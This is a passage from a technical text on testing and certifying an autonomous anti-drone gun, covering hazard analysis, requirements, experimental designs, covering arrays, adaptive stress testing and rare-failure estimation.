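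In the fourth step, the analysts work backwards to the causes. Suppose a drone flies in front of a departing helicopter. The classifier correctly labels the drone, which is inside the sector. The airfield has told the supervisor about the helicopter, but the supervisor is busy with another drone. The firing rules check only the target's label and position, not what is behind it, so the gun fires and the rounds that miss continue towards the helicopter. Even a perfect classifier would not have prevented this, and no test of the classifier would have revealed the problem.

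The analysts also look for cases in which the command is correct but the machine doesn't carry it out, such as a jammed mechanism that keeps the gun firing after the software has sent the command to stop. They also consider enemy actions, such as deliberately flying drones under departing helicopters. Each scenario can lead to a design requirement and a test. In the helicopter scenario, the software needs the positions of friendly aircraft, and testers should unload the gun and fly a drone in front of a helicopter. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a more formal structure for these scenarios so that reviewers can look for gaps.

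The Department of Defense's guidebook describes a case in which experts applied STPA to an uncrewed aircraft that was controlled by a neural network and had already been through the mandatory airworthiness and safety reviews. The team found 50 safety-critical issues that those reviews had missed, including unclear procedures for passing control between the human and the software, and made 49 changes to the flight-test procedures. Nobody knows how many of the issues would have caused an accident.

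STPA doesn't produce probabilities, so it can't show that a hazard is rare enough to accept. The department also warns that the quality of the results varies widely with the analysts' expertise.

The method is harder to apply when a single neural network turns sensor readings directly into actions, because there are no separate components to draw. *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) divides the mission into phases instead. Its example is a simulated delivery drone that learned by trial and reward to fly through a forest. The researchers split the flight into three phases (take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing) and required the drone to stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles. Their next step is to vary conditions such as wind (up to 40 miles per hour), sensor noise and control delays to find failures. The results help set the drone's operating limits, though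 the researchers say their method can't give formal guarantees.

### When several decisions are defensible

Suppose one drone is heading for the fuel store and another for the barracks, and the gun has time to stop only one. Experienced officers might disagree about which to shoot. Ordinary evaluation compares a system's answers with the correct ones, but here there is no agreed correct answer. DARPA (2022), the Pentagon's advanced research agency, gave this as the reason for its In the Moment programme, which tries to measure how closely algorithms match trusted human decision-makers.

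Some decisions are wrong no matter how experts judge the alternatives. The gun must never fire outside its sector or after a veto, and testers can check every recorded decision against such rules. But a gun that never fired would comply with these rules, and rules alone don't determine which drone to shoot first.

For the remaining decisions, testers could show recorded situations to a panel of air-defence officers, without revealing what the gun did, and ask each officer what they would do. They should first measure how often the officers agree with one another. If two officers typically choose the same action in 70 per cent of situations, a gun that agrees with an officer 70 per cent of the time is doing as well as another officer would, and the officers themselves would fail a requirement of 95 per cent agreement. Testers can treat an action that no officer chose as a probable error, although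 officers who trained at the same school may all miss the same correct action.

A panel can also compare how decisions are made. DARPA (2023) suggested looking at how an algorithm assesses a situation, uses specialist knowledge and responds to time pressure. Kitware, one of the programme's contractors, reports in *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* that DARPA wants people to delegate 85 per cent of decisions to the AI, up from 60 per cent in the first phase. The delegation rate measures trust, and people may trust an algorithm because it makes the same mistakes they do.

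Testers can also give trained crews the same trials and use their results as a baseline. This is fairer than comparing the gun with an ideal, and it may show that human crews also miss a third of the drones. The Department of Defense recommends using existing proficiency standards where they fit, but warns that there may be none, or none that apply to the machine.

An autonomous gun needs more testing than a gunner's qualification exam provides, because testers can't count on the gun to show good sense in situations the exam doesn't cover. *Certifying an Autonomous System to Complete Tasks Currently Reserved for Qualified Pilots* reports that an autonomous system completed a pilot's task under controlled conditions, but contrasts this with unanticipated situations in which a pilot would use judgement. Guns and gunners with similar average scores can also pose different risks. Sparrow, Tate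 and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*, point out that machines with the same design and training are likely to fail in the same way. A hundred identical guns may therefore all miss the same drone, which is less likely with a hundred gunners because they make different mistakes.

Testers can also judge decisions by their outcome. Tate, Grier and colleagues (2016), in *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems*, note that a vehicle getting stuck is easy to recognise as a bad outcome, even though choosing a good path across rough ground may be hard. For the gun, testers could count how many drones reached their targets. But a bad decision can have a good outcome by luck, for example if the gun fires at a drone with a helicopter behind it and every round hits the drone.

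Sparrow and colleagues argue that mission scores aren't enough and that testers also need records of what the system perceived, concluded and chose. They discuss an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian, an accident still under investigation when they wrote. The car might have mistaken her for a harmless object, predicted that she would be out of the way in time, or left the braking to the safety driver. Each explanation would call for a different repair.

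Fixing some errors causes others. Making a radar less sensitive to slow-moving objects reduces false alarms, but the radar then misses more slow drones. If the requirement doesn't state which mix of errors the base prefers, the designer will choose it.

### Approving a few tasks first

With task-based certification, the military can approve a system for a few tasks in limited conditions and add more as evidence accumulates, much as a new driver starts with a restricted licence. Tate and colleagues give the example of a reconnaissance drone that struggles in high winds and near tall obstacles. It might first get a licence for light winds over flat ground, then for either stronger winds or obstacles but not both, and finally for general use.

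The gun could start by recommending targets while a soldier approves each shot. The next licence might let it fire at single drones by day, and later ones could let it fire at night and at groups of drones. This way the base gets some protection early, and experience with the easier tasks can provide evidence for the harder ones.

However, a gun that works at night and works against groups of drones may still fail against groups at night. With day or night, clear air or haze, and one drone or several, there are eight combinations. Showing a failure rate of at most 1 in 100 for each combination separately takes 2,392 trials without a failure, compared with 299 for all of them mixed together. The Department of Defense also lists the cost of building realistic scenarios and the subjectivity of judging complex decisions as difficulties. Tate and colleagues warn that design changes may also invalidate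 existing licences.

A restricted licence also depends on people respecting it. A unit whose gun has worked well by day will be tempted to switch it on when drones arrive at night.

### Requirements that let a bad system pass

The gun can meet a requirement for average accuracy and still perform badly in some conditions. Suppose the team requires the classifier to label 95 per cent of objects correctly, and tests it on 900 objects in clear air and 100 in haze. The classifier gets 99 per cent right in clear air and 60 per cent in haze, so it passes with 95.1 per cent overall. Setting a separate threshold for each condition that matters would prevent this, though it takes more trials.

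It also matters whether anyone can explain the failures. The Institute for Defense Analyses describes a system that works 90 per cent of the time and fails the other 10 per cent for no apparent reason. If a gun fails only in strong wind, the military can forbid its use then, but no change to the envelope will exclude failures scattered across ordinary conditions.

Another failure is to move the threshold after seeing the results. If the gun stops 57 per cent of drones and the requirement was 60, someone may argue that 55 would have been enough. A written link between the threshold and the acceptable harm makes this harder, because whoever lowers the number must state how many more drones the base will let through. A subtler version is to remove the foggy trials from the results. Excluding fog from the envelope after finding a problem there is reasonable only if the base will stop using the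 gun in fog. New trials should then confirm that the gun works within the smaller envelope.

Vague requirements cause the most basic problem, because testers and suppliers can read them differently. An example is "The gun shall reliably identify drones and shall not endanger friendly aircraft." The second half could become:

> During an alert, and within the approved limits of visibility, wind and distance, the software shall not order fire while a crewed aircraft is within 50 metres of the line of fire on more than 1 in 1,000 aircraft passes. Testers shall show this with 95 per cent confidence by completing 2,995 independent passes without such an order. At least 299 of these passes shall take place at night, at least 299 in visibility of 2 to 4 kilometres, and at least 299 with a drone between the gun and the aircraft.

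Each of the smaller groups shows, with 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate in one of those conditions is at most 1 in 100. A pass at night with a drone in front of the aircraft can count towards two of these groups.

A gun that never fires would meet this requirement, so the team needs a second one. It could require the gun to stop at least 60 per cent of drones, with 80 per cent confidence, in attacks within the envelope. In 50 independent attacks, the gun would have to stop at least 34. The gun from the earlier example, which stops 65 per cent of drones, would have only about a 39 per cent chance of passing. The team can plan more attacks or accept a lower figure, provided it decides before testing starts.

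## Choosing which scenarios to test

The requirement for the perimeter gun sets the number of aircraft passes the testers must fly and a few of the conditions. The testers still have to choose the rest of each scenario, including which drones to fly, from what direction, in what wind and with how many birds nearby. The gun's twelve factors allow 531,441 combinations. Testers can choose among them using several methods, which suit different purposes. For example, a set of trials that predicts the gun's failure rate well may be a poor way to find out why it fails.

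### Sampling from expected use

The simplest method is to draw scenarios at random from the operational profile, so that each situation turns up in testing about as often as in use. This shows how often the gun will fail at a base if the future resembles the profile. Testers can build much of the profile from records, such as the weather station's readings and the airfield's flight log, but they will have far fewer records of attacks.

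Suppose the base expects 70 per cent of attacks on clear days, 25 per cent on clear nights and 5 per cent under smoke or jamming. Of 300 random draws, only about 15 will involve smoke or jamming. A situation that arises once in 1,000 attacks has a 74 per cent chance of never being drawn. Most of the tests will cover common situations, which are often the easy ones.

With stratified sampling, testers divide the profile into conditions, run a chosen number of trials in each, and weight the results by how often each condition occurs. For example, after engineers improve the gun's classifier, testers might run 100 drone approaches per condition and count a failure whenever the classifier labels the drone as something else.

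| Condition | Failures in 100 runs | Expected share of attacks | Share after the enemy adapts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 1 | 70 per cent | 35 per cent |
| Clear night | 4 | 25 per cent | 15 per cent |
| Smoke or jamming | 20 | 5 per cent | 50 per cent |
| **Weighted failure rate** | | **2.7 per cent** | **about 11 per cent** |

Weighted by how often each condition occurs, the expected failure rate is 0.70 × 1 + 0.25 × 4 + 0.05 × 20, or 2.7 per cent. Pooling the runs without weights would give 25 failures in 300, or 8.3 per cent, which is too high for this base because it gives too much weight to attacks under smoke or jamming.

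The weights also determine how precise the estimate is. If condition i has weight wᵢ, failure rate pᵢ and nᵢ runs, the standard error of the weighted rate is

√[Σ wᵢ² pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / nᵢ]

The standard error here is about 0.9 percentage points, so the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 4.5 per cent. Nearly two thirds of the variance comes from clear days, because they carry most of the weight in the estimate even though they had only one failure.

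### When the enemy sets the weights

An enemy who notices that the gun performs poorly in smoke will use smoke. In the last column of the table, half of the attacks come under smoke or jamming, and the failure rate is 0.35 × 1 + 0.15 × 4 + 0.50 × 20, or 10.95 per cent. The gun now fails four times as often, although neither it nor its test results have changed.

The 2.7 per cent was therefore a prediction for one mixture of conditions, and the gun could do worse in others. If the enemy attacks only under smoke or jamming, the rate rises to 20 per cent. That figure comes from only 100 runs, so its 95 per cent upper confidence bound is about 28 per cent. An official deciding whether the gun can face a capable opponent should look at the rate in the worst condition the opponent can create or wait for. The average is still useful for planning, such as estimating how many drones a second line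 of defence must handle if the enemy doesn't adapt.

Even the 20 per cent is an average. If the testers used smoke in 50 of those runs and jamming in the other 50, and all the failures came under jamming, the gun's failure rate under jamming is 40 per cent. The testers could find this by splitting the condition in two, but no list of conditions includes every trick, and theirs will omit any they haven't thought of, such as the use of brown cloth.

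The best way to divide the test runs also depends on the weights. Testers get the most precise estimate of the weighted failure rate by dividing the runs in proportion to wᵢ√[pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)], where wᵢ is the weight of each condition and pᵢ is its rough failure rate from earlier tests. With the peacetime weights, 300 runs split into 151 on clear days, 106 at night and 43 under smoke or jamming. With the enemy's weights, the split is 40, 33 and 227. A team that isn't sure which weights will apply could reasonably do 100 runs in each condition.

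The weights assigned to scenarios soon become outdated, partly because adversaries adapt. Porter and colleagues recommend measuring how quickly adversaries can develop ways to exploit a system and how quickly its owners can counter them, instead of testing against a fixed list of exploits. If an enemy needs two weeks to find a weakness and the supplier needs three months to fix it, the system could remain exploitable for months even if its average score was good on the day of the test. Users also change the mix of scenarios by finding new uses for a system. The Department of Defense gives the example of the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb designed to hit static targets such as buildings, which crews learned to use against moving vehicles.

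### Experiments that separate causes

Stratified sampling shows which conditions the gun does badly in but may not show why. Designed experiments vary several factors in a planned pattern so that testers can separate their effects. The Department of Defense says its regulations require scientific test methods of this kind for all its systems.

A factorial design tries every combination of a few factors. Take haze and drone size, with two levels each, and suppose the classifier gets these results:

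| | Large drone | Small drone |
|---|---|---|
| Clear air | 99 per cent correct | 97 per cent correct |
| Haze | 96 per cent correct | 70 per cent correct |

Haze alone lowers performance by three percentage points, and small size alone lowers it by two. A tester who varied one factor at a time would expect about 94 per cent for a small drone in haze and would never test that combination, which actually gives 70 per cent. Statisticians call this an interaction because the effect of one factor depends on the level of another.

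Factorial designs also use each run to estimate the effect of every factor. Three factors with two levels each give eight combinations, and ten runs of each make 80. If one factor is haze, the tester estimates its effect by comparing the 40 hazy runs with the 40 clear ones, and the same 80 runs provide equally large comparisons for the other two factors. Varying one factor at a time from a common baseline would divide the 80 runs among four settings, leaving only 20 on each side of every comparison.

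The team should fly the runs in random order as far as the weather allows. If it flies all the hazy runs in the second week and the camera slowly drifts out of focus, the resulting errors will look like an effect of haze.

Twelve two-level factors have 4,096 combinations, too many to run all of them on a test range. A well-chosen set of 32 can estimate the effect of every factor without confusing it with any interaction between two factors, but many of these interactions cannot be told apart. The tester may learn that either the combination of haze and small drones or the combination of wind and birds is causing a problem, and need more runs to find out which.

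When some combinations are impossible, such as a helicopter flight in fog too dense for its pilot, a standard fraction may not fit. An optimal design solves this by computer. The tester writes down a statistical model, and the program picks the runs that estimate it most precisely. If the model is a straight line relating performance to visibility x, the variance of the estimated slope is

σ² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²

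where σ² is the random variation between runs and x̄ is the average visibility tested. The program makes the denominator as large as possible by putting half the runs at the best visibility and half at the worst. With six runs, this cuts the variance to less than half of what even spacing would give.

Testing at just the two extremes of fog density is optimal only if performance follows the straight line the tester assumed. A classifier that fails only in moderate fog would pass at both extremes, and the analysis would then fit a straight line with high confidence through a range nobody tested. A few runs in moderate fog make the estimate of the slope slightly less precise, but they are worth including because they can reveal this kind of failure.

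### A covering array for the gun

Estimating effects takes many runs, but testers sometimes only need to know whether any combination of two or three conditions makes the system fail outright. Covering arrays are designed for this. NIST (2019), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, contrasts them with orthogonal arrays, in which every combination appears equally often. A covering array must include each combination at least once, so it is never larger than the orthogonal array and exists for any number of factors.

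The gun's twelve factors form 66 pairs. Each factor has three levels, numbered 1 to 3, so each pair has nine combinations of levels, for a total of 594. A single test covers 66 of these, one for each pair of factors, and the 15 tests below cover all 594. Each three-digit entry gives the levels of the three factors named at the top of its column. For light, 1 is day, 2 is dusk and 3 is night. For visibility, 1 is clear air, 2 is light fog and 3 is dense fog.

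| Test | Size, speed, altitude | Direction, number of drones, light | Visibility, wind, background | Birds, jamming, friendly aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 111 | 111 | 111 | 111 |
| 2 | 111 | 222 | 222 | 222 |
| 3 | 111 | 333 | 333 | 333 |
| 4 | 222 | 111 | 222 | 333 |
| 5 | 222 | 222 | 333 | 111 |
| 6 | 222 | 333 | 111 | 222 |
| 7 | 333 | 111 | 333 | 222 |
| 8 | 333 | 222 | 111 | 333 |
| 9 | 333 | 333 | 222 | 111 |
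| 10 | 123 | 123 | 123 | 123 |
| 11 | 231 | 231 | 231 | 231 |
| 12 | 312 | 312 | 312 | 312 |
| 13 | 132 | 132 | 132 | 132 |
| 14 | 213 | 213 | 213 | 213 |
| 15 | 321 | 321 | 321 | 321 |

Tests 1 to 15 contain every combination of levels for any two factors. If the factors are in different columns, such as light and visibility, all nine combinations appear in tests 1 to 9. If they share a column, such as visibility and wind, the three combinations with equal levels appear in tests 1 to 9, and the six with different levels appear in tests 10 to 15.

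Kokkala, Meagher and colleagues (2019), in *On the Structure of Small Strength-2 Covering Arrays*, list 14 tests as the proven minimum for covering every pair of settings across ten three-level factors, so twelve factors need at least 14. The smallest published arrays for twelve factors have 15 tests, at most one more than the minimum, and 15 tests are enough for up to twenty factors.

The 15-test array covers at most 3,300 of the 5,940 possible combinations of settings for three factors. For example, it never tests strong jamming on a clear night, although it includes every pair of those three conditions. Covering all 5,940 takes 45 tests with the smallest array listed in *New Bounds for Ternary Covering Arrays Using a Parallel Simulated Annealing* (Avila-George, Torres-Jimenez and Hernández, 2012). A smaller array may exist, but it would need at least 40 tests, because *New Covering Array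 Numbers* (2017) puts the minimum for nine factors between 40 and 45, and twelve factors can't need fewer tests than nine.

| Combinations covered | Smallest array listed in 2012, except for pairs | Time at 20 minutes a test, day and night |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 15 | 5 hours |
| All triples | 45 | 15 hours |
| All sets of four | 201 | 3 days |
| All sets of five | 600 | 8 days |
| All sets of six | 2,181 | 30 days |
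| All twelve factors | 531,441 | 20 years |

Testers can download ready-made covering arrays from NIST, whose library holds almost 22,000. Grömping cautions in *Covering Arrays for Practitioners* that some of them are much larger than the smallest known. The standard reference for the smallest known sizes was a set of tables kept by the mathematician Charles Colbourn, which disappeared from his university's website in 2025 after he retired. The tables give only the arrays' sizes and a brief note of the method for constructing them. In *Implementing uniform covering arrays based on the Colbourn tables*, Grömping (2026) says where copies of the tables can be found and explains how to construct many of the arrays.

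The array's guarantee depends on how the tester defines the factors. *M$^3$-Test* (2026) makes this point about tests of AI models that answer questions about images. If the gun's testers merge visibility and wind into one "weather" factor with nine levels, an array that covers all pairs will include every combination of visibility, wind and any third factor, but it will need at least 27 tests.

### Do only a few factors interact?

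Covering arrays are useful if most failures depend on few factors, and there is good evidence for this in conventional software. *On the covering array number of 3-uniform qualitative independence hypergraphs* cites studies by NIST and others of medical software, web browsers and NASA applications, in which interactions among a small number of factors caused most failures. A plausible reason is that few branches in a program test as many as six conditions at once. A mistake inside a branch such as "if the radar is jammed and more than one drone is present" appears whenever both conditions hold.

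A learned classifier has no such branches. It combines thousands of pixel values, and fog, low sun, distance and a dark hillside may each remove a little contrast until the drone disappears, even if no two of them would be enough to hide it. Many classifier failures may still involve only one or two factors, since dense fog alone can hide a drone, but the studies of browsers and medical software don't show this. *TestifAI* (2026), a paper on testing deep learning systems, describes the idea that most failures involve only a few factors as an assumption.

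The gun's testers can check this for their own classifier by choosing six factors, running all 729 combinations in a simulator, and counting how many failures depend on four or more factors. They could then see which failures a covering array would have missed. If it would have missed many, they should not rely on a covering array for twelve factors. *M$^3$-Test* uses a similar approach, comparing a reduced set of tests with a complete library of results.

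Covering arrays are also less reliable when results vary by chance. The statistical software JMP assumes, when it builds them, that tests are deterministic, meaning that the same settings always give the same result. In a live trial, "small drone, light fog" produces a slightly different image every time, so the result can vary. If the gun fails in 20 per cent of such trials, a single test will miss the problem four times out of five. Fourteen repetitions give a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure, but repeating all 45 tests that often takes 630 trials. Flying a covering array once is still a good way to find failures that happen nearly every time, such as a software crash when jamming starts while two drones are in view.

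### Filling the gaps between levels

All the designs so far test each factor at a few fixed levels, and a failure may lie between them. Space-filling designs spread the runs across the whole range of each factor. In the best known, the Latin hypercube, a tester with 20 runs divides each factor's range into 20 equal slices and chooses the runs so that every slice of every factor contains exactly one. If visibility ranges from 2 to 10 kilometres, one run falls between 2 and 2.4 kilometres, another between 2.4 and 2.8, and so on. A three-level design would test only three visibilities, however many runs it had.

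Latin hypercube sampling suits a simulator, where the tester can set visibility to 3.7 kilometres, much better than a test range, where visibility depends on the weather. The results show how performance changes across the operating envelope and where it changes abruptly. A single random draw can still produce correlated variables, such as the fastest drones always flying in the clearest air, so software usually generates many hypercubes and keeps one whose points are well separated.

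Tests can cover each factor evenly and still miss most combinations. Splitting each of twelve ranges in half gives 4,096 regions, and 200 runs leave at least 95 per cent of them untested. Small regions of failure are also easy to miss. If the gun fails only when visibility, distance and speed are each within a particular tenth of their ranges, the failures occupy a thousandth of the space, and 200 runs have about an 82 per cent chance of missing them.

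Sequential designs use earlier results to choose later trials. After an initial set of runs, the tester fits a surrogate, a simple statistical model that predicts the system's performance in untested conditions and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. A program then proposes the trial from which the tester would learn the most, often near the predicted border between acceptable and unacceptable performance. The tester runs it, refits the model and repeats the process.

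Using earlier results to choose the next test can greatly reduce the number of tests needed. Suppose the gun works in clear air, fails in thick fog, and changes from one to the other at an unknown visibility between 2 and 10 kilometres. If each simulated test gave a definite answer, testing the midpoint of the remaining range each time would locate the change to within 250 metres in five tests. An evenly spaced grid would need 31. Because results vary randomly, tests must be repeated, but the midpoint method still needs fewer than the grid.

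Errors in the surrogate model can go unnoticed if it never proposes trials in the conditions where it is wrong. For example, if it has learned that the gun does well above 5 kilometres, it may never propose a trial at 8 kilometres, where low sun causes a second kind of failure. The Department of Defense advises testers to check surrogates for overfitting (matching the quirks of past runs too closely) and their errors for bias. A simple precaution is to choose perhaps one trial in five at random.

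Failure counts from a sequential design can't be used directly as failure rates, because testers deliberately chose difficult conditions. The same applies to counts from methods that actively search for failures. A model fitted to the sequential test results can still predict the failure rate for a given operational profile, if separate trials show that its predictions are accurate.

### Coverage inside the network

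Besides varying external conditions such as wind and fog, researchers have tried to measure how much of a neural network's internal behaviour a set of tests exercises. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) surveys these methods. One of them, DeepCT, records which combinations of neurons (the network's small computing units) the tests have activated, and generates new inputs to fill the gaps. This takes a lot of computation for large networks because they have so many combinations.

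Another method in the survey, LV-CIT, covers combinations of labels in images that contain several objects, which would be relevant to a gun whose camera often captures a drone and a bird together. With four kinds of object, five images cover every combination of presence and absence for any two kinds, and NIST gives five as the minimum. One image shows an empty sky, and each of the others leaves out a different kind of object. A third method divides the network's latent space, its compressed internal description of images, into regions containing equal shares of the data and tests combinations of regions. This method has a weakness for military use because the regions come from existing data, which may contain nothing resembling a drone disguised in a way that nobody has photographed.

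*M$^3$-Test* cites research showing that tests can increase neuron coverage without finding more defects. It therefore judges a set of tests by the failures that appear when testers alter inputs the model had handled correctly. For the gun, testers would take images of drones that the classifier labels correctly, add combinations of haze, blur and glare, and count the new mistakes. *TestifAI* objects that earlier uses of covering arrays in deep learning aimed at diverse inputs and didn't model how combined disturbances affect the network. Neuron coverage can suggest where to look for more test images, but the gun's testers shouldn't accept it as evidence that the gun is safe.

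### Spending a fixed budget

The methods differ in what they can tell the testers and in what they leave out.

| Method | Question it answers | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Random draws from the profile | How often will the gun fail in expected use? | Rare conditions, and an enemy who changes the profile |
| Stratified sampling | How often does it fail in each condition? | Differences within a condition |
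| Factorial and optimal designs | Which factors matter, and how do they combine? | Effects the model leaves out, and failures between levels |
| Covering arrays | Does any pair or triple of conditions cause failure? | Larger combinations, and failures that happen only sometimes |
| Latin hypercubes | How does performance vary across the envelope? | Small pockets, especially with many factors |
| Sequential designs | Where does performance become unacceptable? | Failures where the surrogate wrongly predicts success |

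Suppose the team has a simulator and has time for 600 live trials, which would take 25 eight-hour working days. It should start in the simulator with a Latin hypercube of a few thousand runs, followed by a sequential design around the conditions where the gun seems to fail. This uses no live trials and shows which factors are worth testing live.

The team could then fly the 45-test covering array once to find combinations that make the whole system fail, including through radar or turret faults that the simulator leaves out. Engineers should fix these problems before anyone measures failure rates. Another 80 trials could go to a factorial experiment on the three factors that mattered most in the simulator, which would also check whether the simulator predicted their effects correctly. A further 75 trials, chosen one at a time, would find where performance stops being acceptable in real weather.

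That leaves 400 trials for stratified sampling, 100 each for clear days, clear nights, smoke and jamming, with the remaining details drawn at random from the profile. The team should save these trials until the engineers have stopped changing the software. If the system completes all 100 trials in one condition without a failure, the team can be 95 per cent confident only that its failure rate in that condition is below about 3 per cent. If the commander needs a failure rate below 1 in 100 under jamming, the team would need another 199 jamming trials, taken from the other conditions or funded by a larger budget.

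## Searching simulations for failures and checking them against live trials

A simulator can run the perimeter gun through more engagements overnight than a test range can stage in years. Testers can use those runs to find failures for engineers to fix or to estimate how often the gun will fail at the base, but the two purposes need different runs. A program that searches for failures might get the gun to fire at a helicopter in 300 of 1,000 runs, but, as with sequential designs, that 30 per cent does not estimate the failure rate at the base. Runs drawn at random from ordinary use can easily miss a rare failure. If the gun makes this mistake once in 10,000 ordinary passes, 1,000 random runs have a 90 per cent chance of giving engineers no example of it to work from.

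### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing searches a simulator for the most likely sequence of events that ends in a failure. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, describe the method and apply it to a system that warns pilots of mid-air collisions. For the gun, it would work like this:

1. The testers define the failure, such as an order to fire while a crewed aircraft is within 50 metres of the line of fire.
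2. They list the disturbances that can occur, such as gusts, sensor noise, birds and helicopter turns, and use weather records and flight logs to give each a probability.
3. A search program chooses the disturbances for each moment of a run, and the simulator calculates how the gun responds.
4. The run receives a score. The program uses reinforcement learning to choose disturbances that score higher next time.
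5. After thousands of runs, the testers look at the one with the highest score.

A run that ends in a failure earns a fixed bonus, while any other run loses more points the further it was from a failure. At every step, the score also includes the logarithm of the probability of the chosen disturbance, which favours likely sequences. Suppose the gun fails after three independent gusts with a probability of 0.1 each, and also after one flock of birds with a probability of 0.02. The gusts have a combined probability of 0.001 and add −6.9 to the score, while the flock adds −3.9, so the flock scores higher. Without this term, the program could report implausible failures. In a driving simulator, for example, it could always make an oncoming car swerve at the last moment.

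The testers don't need access to the software's inner workings. Lee and colleagues received the collision-avoidance system as a compiled program whose internal state they could not see. Their search program chose the seeds for the simulator's random number generator. The same seeds always produce the same disturbances, so the researchers could replay any failure exactly.

The researchers tested a prototype of ACAS X, which later became the standard successor to TCAS. They searched 100 simulated encounters between two aircraft and found a near collision (within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically) in 18 of them. In one, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds the simulated pilot took to react to a warning, so the pilot began to climb from below the other aircraft. In others, one aircraft suddenly accelerated towards the other as they were about to pass. The researchers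 thought these cases were even rarer than their model implied, because the simulator left out the earlier traffic alerts that real pilots receive.

The encounters started from positions likely to lead to a near collision, and the program then tried to cause one, so the 18 per cent is not a collision risk. MIT Lincoln Laboratory estimated that risk separately by simulating far more encounters. In a set of 75 million, a later version of ACAS X had near collisions in about 0.036 per cent of encounters, compared with 0.044 per cent for TCAS. In a different set of 100,000, the rates were 1.9 and 4.1 per cent. ACAS X did better in both sets, but the rates depended heavily on which encounters the laboratory simulated.

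In the other 82 encounters, Lee and colleagues could not tell whether a near collision was impossible or the search had missed one. Testers can't apply the zero-failure rule to a search that finds no failures, because its runs are neither independent nor drawn from expected use.

The method also tends to produce unavoidable failures and to rediscover the same types, as Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) found in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*. When they built knowledge about driving into the search, it found a wider range of failures. The gun's testers could similarly exclude runs in which a helicopter appears after the rounds have left the barrel. Detailed simulators also take a lot of computing to run. Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021), in *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, used failures from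 a crude simulator to guide the search in a detailed one, and that search then needed far fewer steps.

An enemy's tactics don't have probabilities the way gusts do. If testers give a tactic such as brown cloth a low probability because nobody has tried it yet, the search will avoid it. They should instead let the program choose any tactic the enemy could carry out, without penalty, and assign probabilities only to things like weather, noise and birds.

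Lee and colleagues also developed a version that compares two systems. It runs them side by side and looks for likely situations in which one fails and the other doesn't. After engineers retrain the gun's classifier, this could reveal mistakes that the new classifier makes but the old one didn't, even if the new one is better on average.

### Searching for the edge of good performance

Boundary search looks for places where a small change in the scenario causes a large change in the result. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory built the Range Adversarial Planning Tool to do this, so that military test ranges could better choose the few live tests they can afford. *Delivering Test and Evaluation Tools for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles to the Fleet* (Mullins, Stankiewicz and colleagues, 2017) applies the tool to a simulated underwater vehicle. The vehicle had to cross a two-kilometre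 area to a goal and reach a recovery point before its battery ran out. The tool could move three square obstacles, each 400 metres wide, that stood in the way. If the vehicle calculated that it no longer had enough charge to finish the mission, it headed for the recovery point.

The tool simulates some missions and fits a surrogate model to the results, as in the sequential designs described earlier. It then chooses an arrangement of obstacles where the predicted performance changes steeply and the uncertainty is still high, simulates it, and refits the model. It repeats this until it has used up its runs, then groups missions by outcome, such as "reached the goal and returned" or "returned without reaching the goal". Finally, it picks out pairs of missions with nearly the same obstacles but different outcomes, which testers can run live on the test range.

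On mathematical functions with known boundaries, the search covered almost the whole boundary with fewer than half the runs a Latin hypercube needed. But the number of runs still rose sharply when the number of inputs increased from two to three, so the method doesn't remove the basic problem of too many combinations.

That version assumed that the same scenario always gives the same result. Mullins, Stankiewicz and Huntley (2019), in *Search-Based Testing Methods for Evaluating the Resilience of Autonomous Unmanned Underwater Vehicles*, added varying currents and a navigation system that drifted. They generated 40,000 scenarios and ran each ten times. In one scenario, the vehicle succeeded completely on one run, missed its survey area on another, and entered a forbidden area on a third. As the drift increased, the boundary between success and failure widened until it filled the whole test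 space. In related tests on artificial functions with a very wide boundary, the search did no better than spreading the runs evenly.

The researchers got clearer results by measuring continuous quantities, such as the distance to a waypoint, instead of only success or failure. In one pair of missions on either side of the pass/fail boundary, the vehicle behaved the same way except that it touched the forbidden area in one of them. In a pair they found with the continuous measures, the vehicle made different decisions about when to head home. The gun's testers should likewise record when the software decides to fire and where it aims, because the same decision can lead to a hit or a miss depending on the wind.

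Mullins and colleagues argue that live tests are wasted where performance is already certain. This is reasonable only if the simulator correctly places the boundary between success and failure, so the gun's testers should reserve a few live trials for conditions in which the simulator predicts easy success.

### Estimating a rare failure rate

Suppose the gun orders fire in 1 of every 10,000 simulated helicopter passes, and the testers want to measure this rate, p. If they draw n runs from the operational profile, the relative error of their estimate (its standard error divided by p) is

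√[(1 − p) / (np)]

A relative error of 10 per cent takes about a million runs, which produce about 100 failures.

Importance sampling can reduce this number by making dangerous conditions more common in the simulator. To correct for the change, the testers weight each run by its probability in real use divided by its probability in the biased simulator. For example, suppose a gust occurs with probability 0.1 at each of three moments in real use, and the testers raise this to 0.5. Each gust multiplies the weight by 0.1/0.5, or 0.2, and each moment without a gust multiplies it by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8. A run with two gusts and one calm moment has a weight of 0.2 × 0.2 × 1.8, or 0.072. To estimate the failure rate, the testers add up the weights of the runs that failed and divide by the total number of runs.

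If 10 per cent of runs fail in the biased simulator and all the failures have the same weight, that weight must be 0.0001/0.1, or 0.001. In 900 runs, the testers would see about 90 failures, and 90 × 0.001 / 900 gives the correct rate of 1 in 10,000. The number of runs needed for a relative error r is

n = [(1 + c²)/q − 1] / r²

where q is the share of runs that fail in the biased simulator and c is the standard deviation of the failures' weights divided by their average. With equal weights, c is zero, and 900 runs are enough for a 10 per cent error. That is about 1,100 times fewer than ordinary simulation needs.

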